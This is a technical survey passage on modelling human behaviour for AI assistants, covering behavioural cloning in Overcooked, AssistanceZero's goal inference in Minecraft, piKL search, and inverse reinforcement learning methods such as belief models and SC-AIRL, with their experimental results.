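*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) established the practice of training an assistant with a cloned person. The researchers used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by filling pots with onions and serving the soup. Both cooks are given this aim, so there is no reward to infer. For each of five kitchens, they cloned players from about 16 recorded games, then trained an assistant by reinforcement learning with the clone as its partner. For comparison, they trained other assistants whose only partners were copies of themselves or other programs. These assistants learned to play as if their partner were as skilled as they were.

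Sixty people then each played with one of the assistants. Those with the clone-trained assistant scored significantly higher overall. It did best in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. The assistants trained without a human model had rigid habits. In one kitchen, they used only the upper pot and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the lower one. The clone-trained assistant had a smaller advantage with people than with a second clone kept for testing. The researchers suspect that people learned to work around an awkward partner, which a clone cannot do.

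Carroll and colleagues raise the possibility that any sufficiently varied partner would have helped as much as a human-like one, but they doubt it. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) gives the idea some support, since agents trained with a range of deliberately imperfect partners also worked well with 40 real players.

Testing with people is expensive, as Fukushima and Puphal point out in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026), so clones remain common stand-ins. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still builds its stand-ins from the 2019 recordings. A small set of recordings may contain few examples of unusual behaviour. Fukushima and Puphal studied 425 human games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. In about 4 percent of plays, the player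 acted on a hint that touched a different card, a convention that none of the artificial agents in the study learned to use. Such plays occurred less than once per game on average, so a clone trained on a few games would have few examples to learn from.

### An assistant that has to guess the house

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) adds a goal that the assistant does not know. It describes the problem as an *assistance game*, in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state of the environment, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the assistant, and θ represents the goal. Only the human knows θ, so the assistant has to infer it from what the human does, early enough to be useful. *MindZero* (2026) describes why timing is difficult in a similar task. If the assistant guesses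 late, there is little left to help with, but if it guesses early and is wrong, it can do a lot of damage before it corrects the guess.

Fixing a human model π_H(a|s, θ) turns the game into a single-player problem, because the human becomes part of the environment. The assistant that earns the most reward with that model is a *best response* to it, but it may do poorly with people who behave differently.

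The task is to build a house in a Minecraft world of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each of which is empty or holds one of nine types of block. The human sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the human does with them. Both earn 1 when either makes a correct change and lose 1 when either makes an incorrect one. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Minecraft players built the houses for an earlier study, and Laidlaw and colleagues kept some out of training for the tests. The assistant can give some help with little knowledge of the goal, such as digging out the foundation once the human has outlined it, but it needs to know much more to place the decorations.

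The human model was trained on 18 recorded building sessions by five people. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the rest an experienced player helped but could not see the blueprint or talk with the person. The model, a clone, learned to predict each person's next action from the blueprint, the current state of the building and the person's previous actions.

Eighteen sessions are little data for a neural network, and several measures to get more out of them proved important. One was to swap block types at random in both the blueprint and the building, so that the clone would learn to match the blueprint whatever the material. Without this, the average negative log-likelihood for people building alone rose from 1.89 to 2.41 nats. It also rose to 2.13 when the clone had no memory of earlier steps. In theory, the current state and the goal should be enough to predict an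 optimal builder, but a real builder's past actions also reveal skill and habits. Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution, which the next section explains, also uses past actions in this way.

### Eight models of a builder

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour. Two learned to build from rewards, without human data. One used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a bonus for randomness that makes it roughly Boltzmann-rational. The other used AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with search. Three were clones, trained on the solo sessions, the assisted sessions or both. The last three each combined one of the clones with search, using a method called piKL. The table shows each model's prediction error in nats and how much of a house it had built alone after 10 and 20 minutes.

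| Human model | Error, people alone | Error, people with an assistant | Built in 10 min | Built in 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
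| piKL, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% | 95% |

An error of 1.89 nats means that the best clone typically gave about 15 percent probability to the person's next action. That is good for a game with more than 20,000 possible actions, even though most are impossible at any given moment. The PPO model typically gave the person's next action a probability of about 1 in 200,000. Giving every action in the game equal probability would have produced a lower error, about 9.9 nats.

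The PPO model predicted people very badly, but it was a harsh test of Boltzmann rationality. The model learned from rewards alone, so nothing in its training matched its noise to the noise in the recordings. A noisier version would probably have predicted people much better but built more slowly. The table does show that people don't build houses the way a nearly optimal program does, and that five people's recordings were enough to learn a good deal about the difference.

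### Why good predictors make bad builders

The best clone predicted people's actions better than any other model in the comparison, yet after 20 minutes it had built only 71 percent of the house, compared with 95 percent for people. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that *compounding errors* are the cause. A clone learns from recordings of people, and a small mistake, such as putting a block in an odd place, can lead it into a situation that the recordings don't contain. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything in the recordings. In an extreme case, Carroll and colleagues found that their clones sometimes walked into each other over and over, so they added a rule that made a clone act at random if it had stayed in one place for three steps.

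*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives the usual form of the bound:

J(person) − J(clone) ≤ C(H) × ε

J is the average total reward, ε is the clone's prediction error in the situations people visit, and H is the number of steps in the task. C(H) measures how quickly errors build up, and in the worst cases it doubles with every step. Even when it grows more slowly, rare mistakes add up over a long task. A clone that makes an average of one irreparable mistake per 1,000 steps has only a 22 percent chance of finishing a 1,500-step building session without one.

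How bad the problem gets depends on the task. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors tend to build up less severely when actions come from a fixed list, as in both games here, than when a robot controls its movements continuously. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggests that the main cause may be that the clone cannot represent the form of the policy it is copying, in which case more recordings of the same kind would not help. The standard remedy, called DAgger and described in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), is to let the clone act, ask people what they would do in the situations it reaches, and train it again on their answers. This works well when an expert is available, but it takes more of people's time than recording them.

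Compounding errors do little harm when an observer uses a clone only to interpret a recording, because the recorded person's actions determined the situations and the clone only has to estimate how likely each action was. The errors matter when an assistant trains by playing with the clone for thousands of sessions, because the clone's own actions then determine the situations. If the clone keeps getting stuck, for example, the assistant will learn to help a partner who keeps getting stuck.

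### Search that stays close to the clone

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had found the same weakness in board games, where clones of strong players play worse than the people they copy. Their method, piKL, looks ahead for moves that earn a high reward but charges a penalty for departing from the clone. If τ is the clone's policy in a given state, it looks for the policy π that maximises

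Σ π(a) Q(s, a) − λ KL(π ‖ τ)

The sum is the expected value of the next action. KL is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and λ sets the price of differing from the clone. For a single decision, the solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

piKL's policy approaches the clone as λ grows and a perfect optimiser as λ shrinks towards zero. If the clone gives every action the same probability, the formula becomes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1/λ. So piKL is a Boltzmann model that starts from a clone of people's recorded behaviour instead of from equal probabilities.

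In chess, Go and Minecraft the program does this by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations and returns more often to the promising ones. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) showed that ordinary tree search guided by a policy τ already approximates this kind of compromise, with the divergence reversed to KL(τ ‖ π). *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) writes the price as C/√N, where C is a setting of the search and N the number of simulations. (The version of this formula in Jacob and colleagues has a plus sign before the penalty. This must be a slip, since it would reward the search for leaving the clone behind.)

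Search can reduce a clone's mistakes in the queue for the meal. Suppose that people who join the queue always stay in it, but their clone leaves by mistake 10 percent of the time at each of the three steps and then gets nothing. The clone then gets the meal only 73 percent of the time. With λ = 3 and no discounting, search calculates that staying is worth 4 and leaving is worth 0. This raises the chance of staying at each step from 90 to 97 percent, and the chance of getting the meal to 92 percent.

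But search also changes the choice at the counter, which the clone had predicted correctly. The person waits only 37.8 percent of the time. Search raises the figure to 62 percent because the meal is worth 3 more than the snack. It cannot distinguish the clone's errors from the person's own bias, so it moves both towards the best action. An observer who used this model to interpret the real person's choices would infer θ = 1.8 instead of 4. That still ranks the meal above the snack, but it is less accurate than the estimate from the clone alone. Search is therefore safest where people are good at the task and most of the shortfall comes from the clone's errors.

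In chess, where players pursue a known goal, Jacob and colleagues added search to existing clones of players at three skill levels. Search raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2 to 54.3 percent for the strongest group, but by only 0.2 points for the weakest. The researchers suggest that stronger players plan further ahead, so a model that plans describes them better. When the penalty for departing from the clone was too small, however, the program predicted people worse than the clone did. In Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, one version predicted human moves about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much.

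In Minecraft, search raised the best clone's prediction error slightly, from 1.89 to 1.98 nats, but increased the amount built in 20 minutes from 71 to 91 percent. Laidlaw and colleagues used both measures to choose the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to the clone. A stronger penalty lowered the error to 1.91 nats but left the model well behind people after 10 minutes. A weaker one raised the error to 2.28 and made the model build faster than people at first. Search increased the error more for people with an assistant, from 1.99 to 2.20. One reason may be that the search was run as if the other player did nothing.

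### How the assistant learns to infer the goal

There are over 10^400 possible houses, so the assistant cannot check one by one how well each explains the human's actions. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to infer the intended house directly, using simulated sessions in which the correct house is known. The program picks a house from the training collection and gives the blueprint to the human model, which starts to build. The assistant acts alongside the human model, choosing its own actions by tree search. After a batch of sessions, the program trains the assistant's network on the records, then starts again with the improved network.

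The network takes in everything that has happened so far. Like AlphaZero, it estimates how promising each action is and how much reward lies ahead. It also predicts the human's next action and the block that belongs in each location. Search needs both predictions, since the result of a move depends on what the human does next and its reward depends on the house. If the network gives a location a 70 percent chance of being stone and a 30 percent chance of being empty, placing stone there earns 0.4 on average. If the chance of stone were 40 percent, placing it would lose 0.2 on average. The assistant can therefore help with the parts of a house it is fairly sure about while it waits for evidence about the rest.

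Training penalises the network's goal prediction by −log p̂(θ | h), where θ is the goal, h is the history and p̂ is the network's predicted probability. Over many simulated sessions, the Bayesian posterior over houses, with the human model as the likelihood, gives the lowest average penalty. The network predicts each location separately, so at best it learns the posterior probabilities of the blocks at each one. It still learns to invert the human model without calculating the posterior explicitly. Schwarzer and colleagues also trained a network to go straight from behaviour to reward, but they needed a labelled example for every demonstration. Here the human model can generate as many labelled sessions as computing time allows, though all of them are ultimately based on 18 real ones. If the human model is wrong, the network learns to make the wrong inference. *Corrigible Assistance in One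 Round* (2026) makes the same point about assistance games in general, where the assistant's beliefs after an action depend on the whole policy it attributes to the human, including what that human would have done with other goals.

Separating the guess about the goal from the choice of action was essential. PPO, which had to learn both from the reward alone, produced assistants that built at most 7 percent of the house. Most of its guesses early in training were wrong and lowered its reward, so it learned to do very little. With the best clone as partner, an AssistanceZero assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the number of blocks the clone placed or broke from 200 to 158. Together they completed 80 percent of the house, compared with 71 percent for the clone alone.

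To find out which human model was best to train with, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight and tested it with all eight. The piKL models seemed to produce the best assistants, and the two reward-based models produced the worst. This is decent evidence that the choice of model matters, but the tests used the same eight models as the training, and three of those were piKL models. That may partly explain why the assistants trained with piKL models did well.

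### The test with people

In the human study, Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant trained with the piKL model that had learned from both kinds of session. Sixteen people each built one house five times. The first build was for practice, and they did the other four in varying order: alone, with this assistant, with an imitator and with an expert human player. Participants did not know which assistant they had. The imitator was a network first trained to predict builders' actions without seeing their blueprints, and then trained further on recordings of a human assistant. Developers train language models in a similar way, first on ordinary text and then on examples of good answers.

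| Assistant | Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned imitator | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

The ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals. People also needed significantly fewer actions to finish the house with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others, though nobody had programmed it to do this. Under a model of how people build, breaking a block is strong evidence that the block doesn't belong there, and houses in the training collection tend to have walls of even height.

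The imitator did badly even though Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings. In simulation it built about 3 percent of the house, compared with 26 percent for AssistanceZero with the same human model. It had only nine sessions of a human assistant to learn from, so the comparison is little evidence of how well imitation would work with plentiful data. It does suggest that scarce recordings may be more useful for modelling the person who needs help than for copying the helper.

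### Assigned goals and real ones

Laidlaw and colleagues knew the reward only because they gave each person a blueprint and assumed that the person wanted to complete it. That is reasonable for a paid participant in a short session, but the participant might also want to finish quickly, or might enjoy placing the roof and resent an assistant that does it first. The score omits these preferences because it counts only correct blocks. Outside a laboratory, people choose what to build, change their minds halfway and sometimes stop because they like the building as it is. A model trained on assigned goals would have to treat the unfinished part as work still to be done.

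Of the assistants trained with different human models, the study also tested only one with people. Its success supports the method as a whole, but nobody knows whether the same participants would have given a lower rating to an assistant trained with the plain clone, or even AlphaZero, as its human model. The prediction errors and simulated tests suggest that they would have. In Overcooked, however, people made up for some of the faults of badly trained assistants, and they might do so in Minecraft too.

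Another uncertainty is how much people change their behaviour when they have help. As a first indication, the clone trained on assisted sessions predicted assisted people a little better than the clone trained on solo sessions did, at 2.06 nats against 2.15. Training on both kinds of session helped more than training only on the matching kind, probably because it doubled the data. But the helper in those recordings was a skilled human, and people may act differently with a program. For instance, they may build one corner clearly to show it what they want, or leave it the boring parts. A model trained on those recordings would miss these signals, which people have more reason to send as the assistant becomes more useful.

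Later work has extended assistance games without settling these questions. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for games that a human and an assistant play repeatedly. Over time, the pair's average reward approaches at least 63 percent of what the best pair of fixed policies would have earned. The guarantee assumes that the human follows an algorithm designed for them, so it doesn't require a realistic model of human behaviour. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users*, study an assistant that can only make suggestions. They show that always suggesting the best action for the task can leave people worse off than no help at all, because the outcome depends on whether people accept the suggestion and what they do if they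 reject it. They estimate both with a hand-written model that has a few parameters and requires no earlier recordings.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied the game to conversation, where a goal is a description in ordinary language and AssistanceZero's search method does not apply. Their assistant keeps a short list of things the user might mean and asks a question only when the answer is likely to improve the result enough to outweigh the burden of asking. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences, compared with 44 percent for an assistant fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. A language model played the user both in the assistant's planning and in the test. The researchers gave the assistant a different user model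 from the one in the test to make the problem more realistic, but they have not yet tried it with real users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) explains that real users matter because the simulated user is the environment for an assistant in training, so any difference between it and a real user is an error in the environment the assistant learned from.

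## Models that fix the structure and learn the rest

Researchers can fix part of a planner by hand and learn the rest, which is a middle option between cloning people and writing the whole planner. The learned part might be a person's beliefs about the world, their habits, what they fail to notice or how far ahead they look. The piKL models of builders, which added search to a clone, are one example. Fixing part of the planner reduces the data needed, but if that part is wrong, the learned part will change to make up for the error.

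### Mistaken beliefs about what actions do

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model people as planning almost optimally but with a wrong idea of how the world responds to their actions. For example, a driver who skids on an icy road may have planned the turn well for a dry one. Reddy and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how objects will move.

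The fixed part is a version of Boltzmann rationality in which the person allows for noise in their own later choices. The usual formula, with β = 1, turns Q-values into action probabilities, and the Q-values satisfy

Q(s, a) = the expected value of r + γV(s′), over the next states s′ that the person believes in

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The program has to learn only the person's beliefs from data. It could learn the real physics by watching what happens after each action, but it can't learn the beliefs that way because the outcome the person expected often doesn't occur. Reddy and colleagues therefore use tasks whose rewards are known, as Algorithm 1 did in the grid experiment. Their program fits a separate set of Q-values for each task and one set of beliefs for all of them. It minimises the negative log-likelihood of the person's actions plus a penalty wherever the Q-values don't satisfy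 the equation. The penalty links beliefs to actions, because an action can have a high Q-value only if the person believes it leads to a good outcome.

For example, the person who wrongly thinks the kitchen forgets half of all orders values the meal at 8, discounts at 0.5 and waits 37.8 percent of the time, so an observer who assumes that they trust the kitchen infers θ = 4. The observer can correct this error by also seeing them choose in a task where the meal is known to be worth 16. Someone who trusted the kitchen would wait 73 percent of the time in that task, but this person waits 50 percent of the time, so the observer concludes that they expect half of all orders to arrive. The observer then solves 0.5 × θ/8 − 1 = −0.5 for the original task and recovers θ = 8.

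This relies on the right discount factor. An observer who assumed the person was trusting and fitted the discount factor would get about 0.4, which explains both tasks equally well and also gives θ = 8. The two explanations differ only when the delay changes. One step from the meal, the doubter waits 73 percent of the time, while a trusting person with the 0.4 discount factor waits 90 percent.

A model that allows a wide range of beliefs about what actions do has to be fitted to more than one known task. If someone only walks towards a single target, every step can be explained by a belief that any action will take them straight there. Reddy and colleagues avoid this by using several tasks with different targets, since no such belief could explain all of them. They also try limiting the outcome a person can expect from each action to one that some real action could produce, as if the person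 had mixed up the controls. In simulations, extra tasks made the learned beliefs more accurate, and so did the restriction when the person's beliefs were not too far from the truth.

The observer recovers a reward by running an ordinary IRL method with the learned beliefs in place of the real physics. Reddy and colleagues tested this only on simulated people in a grid world. It found these people's rewards, while the standard method, which assumed that they knew how the grid worked, failed. Learning the rewards and beliefs together worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues relate this weaker performance to Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

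The test with real people instead measured whether a model of their beliefs could be used to help them. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They played nine tasks with known rewards, each with a different landing site. The model described a player's beliefs about the game with at most seven numbers, such as engine power and game speed. According to the learned model, people played as if the game ran more slowly than it does. The program then helped them by calculating where each key press would have taken the lander in the slower game, and choosing the action that came closest to that result in the real game. With this help, people's rate of successful landings rose significantly, and they crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to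 5.25 on a 7-point scale.

The assistant never inferred a reward, because it needed only the player's beliefs and their latest key press. The result doesn't prove that players held false beliefs. Someone who knows exactly how fast the lander falls but reacts too slowly would also seem to be playing a slower game, and might benefit just as much from assistance that cut the lander's average speed by 30 percent. The difference would matter in a task without time pressure, where false beliefs would still cause mistakes but slow reactions would not.

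### Habits as a prior over whole policies

Under Boltzmann rationality, an observer who knows the reward makes the same prediction each time a person faces the same choice, whatever the person did before. In Laidlaw and Dragan's example, a commuter takes a longer route to work four days in a row, and the model still predicts the better route on the fifth.

They keep the formula but apply it to the person's whole policy instead of to separate actions:

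p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the policy's average total discounted reward. This *Boltzmann policy distribution* is a prior over ways of behaving, in which better policies are more probable. The observer updates the prior after each action it sees, so it learns a person's habits while watching them. Another parameter sets how consistent the observer initially expects people to be.

In a simplified version of the snack-and-meal example, a person who doesn't discount has a fixed probability of waiting, and the observer treats every value of that probability as equally likely except for differences in the reward it brings. With θ = 4 and β = 1, the observer at first predicts that the person will wait 72 percent of the time. After the observer sees the person choose the snack ten times in a row, the prediction falls to 10 percent. An ordinary Boltzmann observer would predict 95 percent both before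 and after.

A real task has too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes in the state and a list of 1,000 random numbers, so that each list produces a different policy. Training favours policies that earn a high reward and differ from one another. They then simulate an episode with each of 50,000 policies and train another network to predict the next action from the episode so far. That network learns to update its predictions without calculating a posterior. The procedure requires a simulator and a known reward but no human data, unlike cognitive-model pretraining, which starts with simulated choices and then adds real ones.

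They tested the predictions on recordings of people in three of the Overcooked kitchens. Each episode lasted about three minutes, and the network could learn a person's habits only from the earlier part of the same episode. A clone trained on a separate set of human recordings predicted only slightly better. These are the same kitchens where Boltzmann rationality did no better than random guessing.

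Most of the recorded actions, however, are standing still, which distorts the comparison. A version of the network trained on random policies, with no information about the reward, seemed to rival the clone, largely because it kept predicting that people would stand still. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out these pauses, this version did badly and Boltzmann rationality looked better. The clone and the policy distribution still did best, with the clone slightly more accurate. So Boltzmann rationality failed in this game partly because it couldn't predict pauses, but modelling habits also helped predict the other actions.

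Laidlaw and Dragan also trained assistants with partners drawn from the distribution. These assistants consistently did better than those trained with Boltzmann partners and came close to those trained with a clone, although the test partner was also a clone, not a person. Surprisingly, letting an assistant remember its partner's earlier actions made little difference. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that assistants with memory are hard to train.

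The reward was known throughout these experiments, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave reward inference to later work. They argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known has no chance of finding the reward when it isn't. That is fair, but a model that predicts well won't necessarily find the reward, and allowing for habits makes repeated choices less informative. Suppose the observer in the simplified example starts with equal odds on θ = 4 and θ = 0.5. After ten snacks, an ordinary Boltzmann observer has practically ruled out 4, while one who allows for habits still gives it a probability of 15 percent. That figure never falls below 11 percent, however many more snacks the person takes, because the model treats a lifelong habit as a single choice. This caution is right if the person is merely stuck in a routine, but it means the observer has to see them in many different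 situations to learn what they want.

### What drivers leave out of their plans

In their work on inattentive drivers, Banerjee and colleagues fix the planner as well as the reward, by assuming that drivers plan optimally with whatever they have noticed. The data supply only the strength of each attentional bias. For a driver in state s, the value of noticing a set of objects C is

V(s, π_C) − |C|

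V is how well the driver would actually do by planning as if only the objects in C existed, and |C| is the number of objects in C, which represents mental effort. A bias adds a weight λ for every object in the set of a certain type, such as an ice patch or a traffic cone. The driver picks a set at the start of the trip, with a probability that rises exponentially with the total, and keeps it until the end. Because the observer can't see which set the driver picked, the program adds up the probability of the observed driving over all possible sets, then searches for the weights that maximize this sum.

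A strong reason to notice an object can therefore hide a bias, as it did for parked cars. If noticing a parked car saves 60 points, a driver with a weight of −10 and one with a weight of −40 will both notice it almost every time and drive the same way. But if noticing a cone saves only 5 points, a driver with a weight of 0 will notice it 98 percent of the time and one with a weight of −5 only 27 percent of the time.

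In the simple game, each of the 1,000 simulated drivers made 125 trips through 25 road layouts. Banerjee and colleagues also simulated 215 drivers in ten real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, with 80 nine-second drives each. In these scenes, the biases depended on how other vehicles were moving, such as whether they were approaching. The method recovered all three biases reliably, but it needed all 12 minutes of each driver's driving to do so. The test was also easy, because the researchers used the same model to generate and interpret the behaviour, and every simulated driver noticed only one other vehicle per drive.

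Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether a reward could explain inattention. They simulated 100 trips by a driver who tends to overlook ice, then fitted a standard IRL model that could add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the noise and the discount factor. The fitted model drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also largely avoided one of two ice patches that the original driver had visited about equally often.

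In this case, the human model's poor predictions revealed that it was wrong, but only because the researchers allowed just a few kinds of bonus. With a separate reward for every action in every state, the standard model could have matched how often the driver took each action, and the mistake would not have shown up in its predictions. Restricting the reward can therefore make a wrong planner easier to detect.

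### Foresight that changes with the situation

The methods described so far assume that a person plans in the same way throughout an episode. But someone may plan further ahead on an empty pavement than in front of an oncoming car. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people plan less deeply under time pressure and adjust their planning to the demands of the task. Its method, SC-AIRL, infers both a reward and a planning depth that varies by state.

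It builds on *adversarial IRL*, or AIRL, which trains two networks against each other. One is a policy that learns to act like the person. The other, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the person's actions from the policy's. In its simplest form, it calculates the probability that an action came from the person as

D(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) / (exp(r(s, a)) + π(a|s))

The discriminator can change only the reward r, so it raises r for actions that the person takes more often than the policy does. The policy then trains on the new reward, and the process repeats. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with unlimited foresight and the environment is deterministic, the learned r matches their true reward up to potential shaping.

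Kim and colleagues replace the single policy with four that share one reward but have different depths. In training, a policy of depth h adds up the rewards from the next h steps and relies on a learned estimate, called a *critic*, for everything after that. The researchers then freeze the reward and the policies and fit a *router*, a small network that gives each depth a probability p(h|s) in each state. The complete model mixes the four policies:

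π(a|s) = Σ p(h|s) × πʰ(a|s)

The sum runs over the depths. The router learns the probabilities that make the person's recorded actions most likely. Kim and colleagues repeat the whole procedure for each participant, which takes about four times the computation of standard AIRL.

Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight. They note that if the critics were perfect, the expected training signal would be the same at every depth. The policies can differ because the critics make errors and shallower policies rely on them more, which is not the same as a person being unable to see past a certain point. Still, in the driving task, deeper policies brake more, accelerate less and crash less often.

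A planner that varies by state also creates a new ambiguity. A person with θ = 4 who doesn't discount might plan fully on quiet days and wait for the meal 95 percent of the time. On busy days they look only three steps ahead, can't see the meal and wait 27 percent of the time. If half of all days are busy, they wait 61 percent of the time overall, and an observer who assumes unlimited foresight infers θ = 1.45. An observer with a router can assign a different depth to each kind of day and recover 4. But someone who always plans fully and finds the meal worthless on busy days would behave identically. SC-AIRL uses one reward function for all depths, but that function takes the state as an input, so it can't rule out that the meal's value to the person depends on how busy the day is.

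### How well SC-AIRL predicts people

Kim and colleagues tested SC-AIRL on two video games. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads without being hit. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane road. Together they played about 9,900 rounds. The researchers held out 8 of the 40 shared road maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios for testing. The table shows the share of actions each model predicted correctly in the test rounds, and its average negative log-likelihood in nats.

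| Model | Crossing, correct | Crossing, error | Driving, correct | Driving, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour clone | 68.9% | 0.95 | 79.4% | 0.62 |
| Simple rule based on time to collision | 48.5% | 1.17 | 79.4% | 0.67 |
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 15.67 | 62.9% | 4.42 |
| One SC-AIRL policy, single depth | 61.0% | 2.11 | 65.4% | 2.68 |
| SC-AIRL, depths mixed once per round | 61.7% | 1.66 | 67.5% | 1.74 |
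| SC-AIRL | 64.7% | 1.58 | 71.8% | 1.51 |

SC-AIRL clearly predicts people better than standard AIRL. On the crossing task, most of the gain comes from limiting the depth, and letting the depth change during a round adds 3.0 points of accuracy. On the driving task, letting the depth change adds 4.3 points, about half of the total gain. A fixed limit may be enough for some purposes. Kim and colleagues mention that in route prediction for Google Maps, looking ten steps ahead worked at least as well as looking ahead without limit.

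The clone did better still on both tasks, and some much simpler predictions come close to SC-AIRL or beat it. On the crossing task, SC-AIRL's error is barely below the 1.61 nats that would result from giving all five actions equal probability. Standard AIRL does far worse than that because it gives almost no probability to many actions that people take. On the driving task, people did nothing in 79.4 percent of the held-out steps. A program that always predicted "do nothing" would be as accurate as the clone and almost 8 percentage points more accurate than SC-AIRL.

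A clone learns to predict actions, so its lead is unsurprising, but compounding errors could still hurt it when it plays the game itself. On the crossing task, clones succeeded 14 percentage points less often than the people they copied, while SC-AIRL agents succeeded 8 points more often. The average gap for individual participants was 19 points for the clones and 18 for SC-AIRL. Kim and colleagues draw no conclusion from that difference, because with only eight test rounds per person, even a perfect model would show a gap of about 12 points. On the driving task, SC-AIRL came slightly closer to people's rate of overtaking every car, with a gap of 12 points, compared with 14 for the clones.

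Two other imitation methods that learn no reward, GAIL and Option-GAIL, predicted fewer actions correctly than standard AIRL on both tasks. SC-AIRL is the best of the reward-learning methods in this comparison, but the clone is the best choice if the only goal is to predict the next action.

### Whether the reward improved

None of these scores measures the quality of the inferred reward. The games had scoring rules, but nobody knows how much each participant cared about points, speed or not being hit, so there is no known true reward to compare it with.

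Kim and colleagues instead compared the rewards that SC-AIRL and standard AIRL learned for each participant. The average correlation was about 0.75 on the crossing task and 0.86 on the driving task. Two runs of SC-AIRL from different starting points produced rewards that correlated at about 0.80 on crossing and 0.87 on driving. Changing the planner therefore changed the reward only slightly more than rerunning the same program did, but it improved the predictions a good deal. Most of that improvement probably came from the policies and the router.

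If the shared reward is right, this agreement is good news, because it means the reward depends little on assumptions about foresight. But the methods could also agree on a wrong reward, because both use the same type of small network for the reward and both add some of the game's real incentives, such as a penalty for collisions, to the learned reward when they train their policies.

The discriminator's formula is another reason for caution. When the policy matches the person perfectly, D must be 1/2 for every action, so r(s, a) must equal the logarithm of π(a|s). Such rewards, familiar from economics, fit perfectly but only restate the behaviour. They are equivalent to the true reward if the person plans with unlimited foresight, but SC-AIRL drops that assumption.

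The learned rewards can differ from the behaviour they are learned from. On the crossing task, they favour moving forward over waiting in all ten types of situation that Kim and colleagues examined, although participants waited more often in six of them. Plausibly, people want to get across and wait only because they are planning around the cars, but the experiment has no independent check on this interpretation. Kim and colleagues describe the reward as a summary of one participant in one environment, and don't treat it as the true reward or apply it elsewhere.

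Researchers could learn more by simulating pedestrians with a known reward and a depth that changes by state, then checking whether SC-AIRL recovers both. With real people, they could change the scoring for half of the participants and see whether the inferred rewards change to match. Kim and colleagues ran a narrower test, refitting only the router to new behaviour generated by the fitted models. The refitted router ranked participants well by how their depth changed near a vehicle, with correlations of 0.90 for crossing and 0.77 for driving. It was worse at measuring how much depth varied overall. When simulated people on the crossing task chose depths without regard to the state, the estimated variation was still more than half as large as before.

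Participants' questionnaires provide weak outside evidence about depth. Drivers who scored higher on motor impulsivity changed depth more when another car was close, with a correlation of 0.42 after controlling for their game scores. However, individual drivers' values varied a lot between training runs, and the matching result for pedestrians was not statistically significant. Depth also varied less in more anxious pedestrians, but Kim and colleagues found that this correlation could arise without state-dependent planning.

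### The fixed and learned parts compared

Only Reddy and colleagues have checked inferred rewards against true ones, and they did so with simulated people.

| Method | What researchers fix | What the data supply | How it recovers a reward | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
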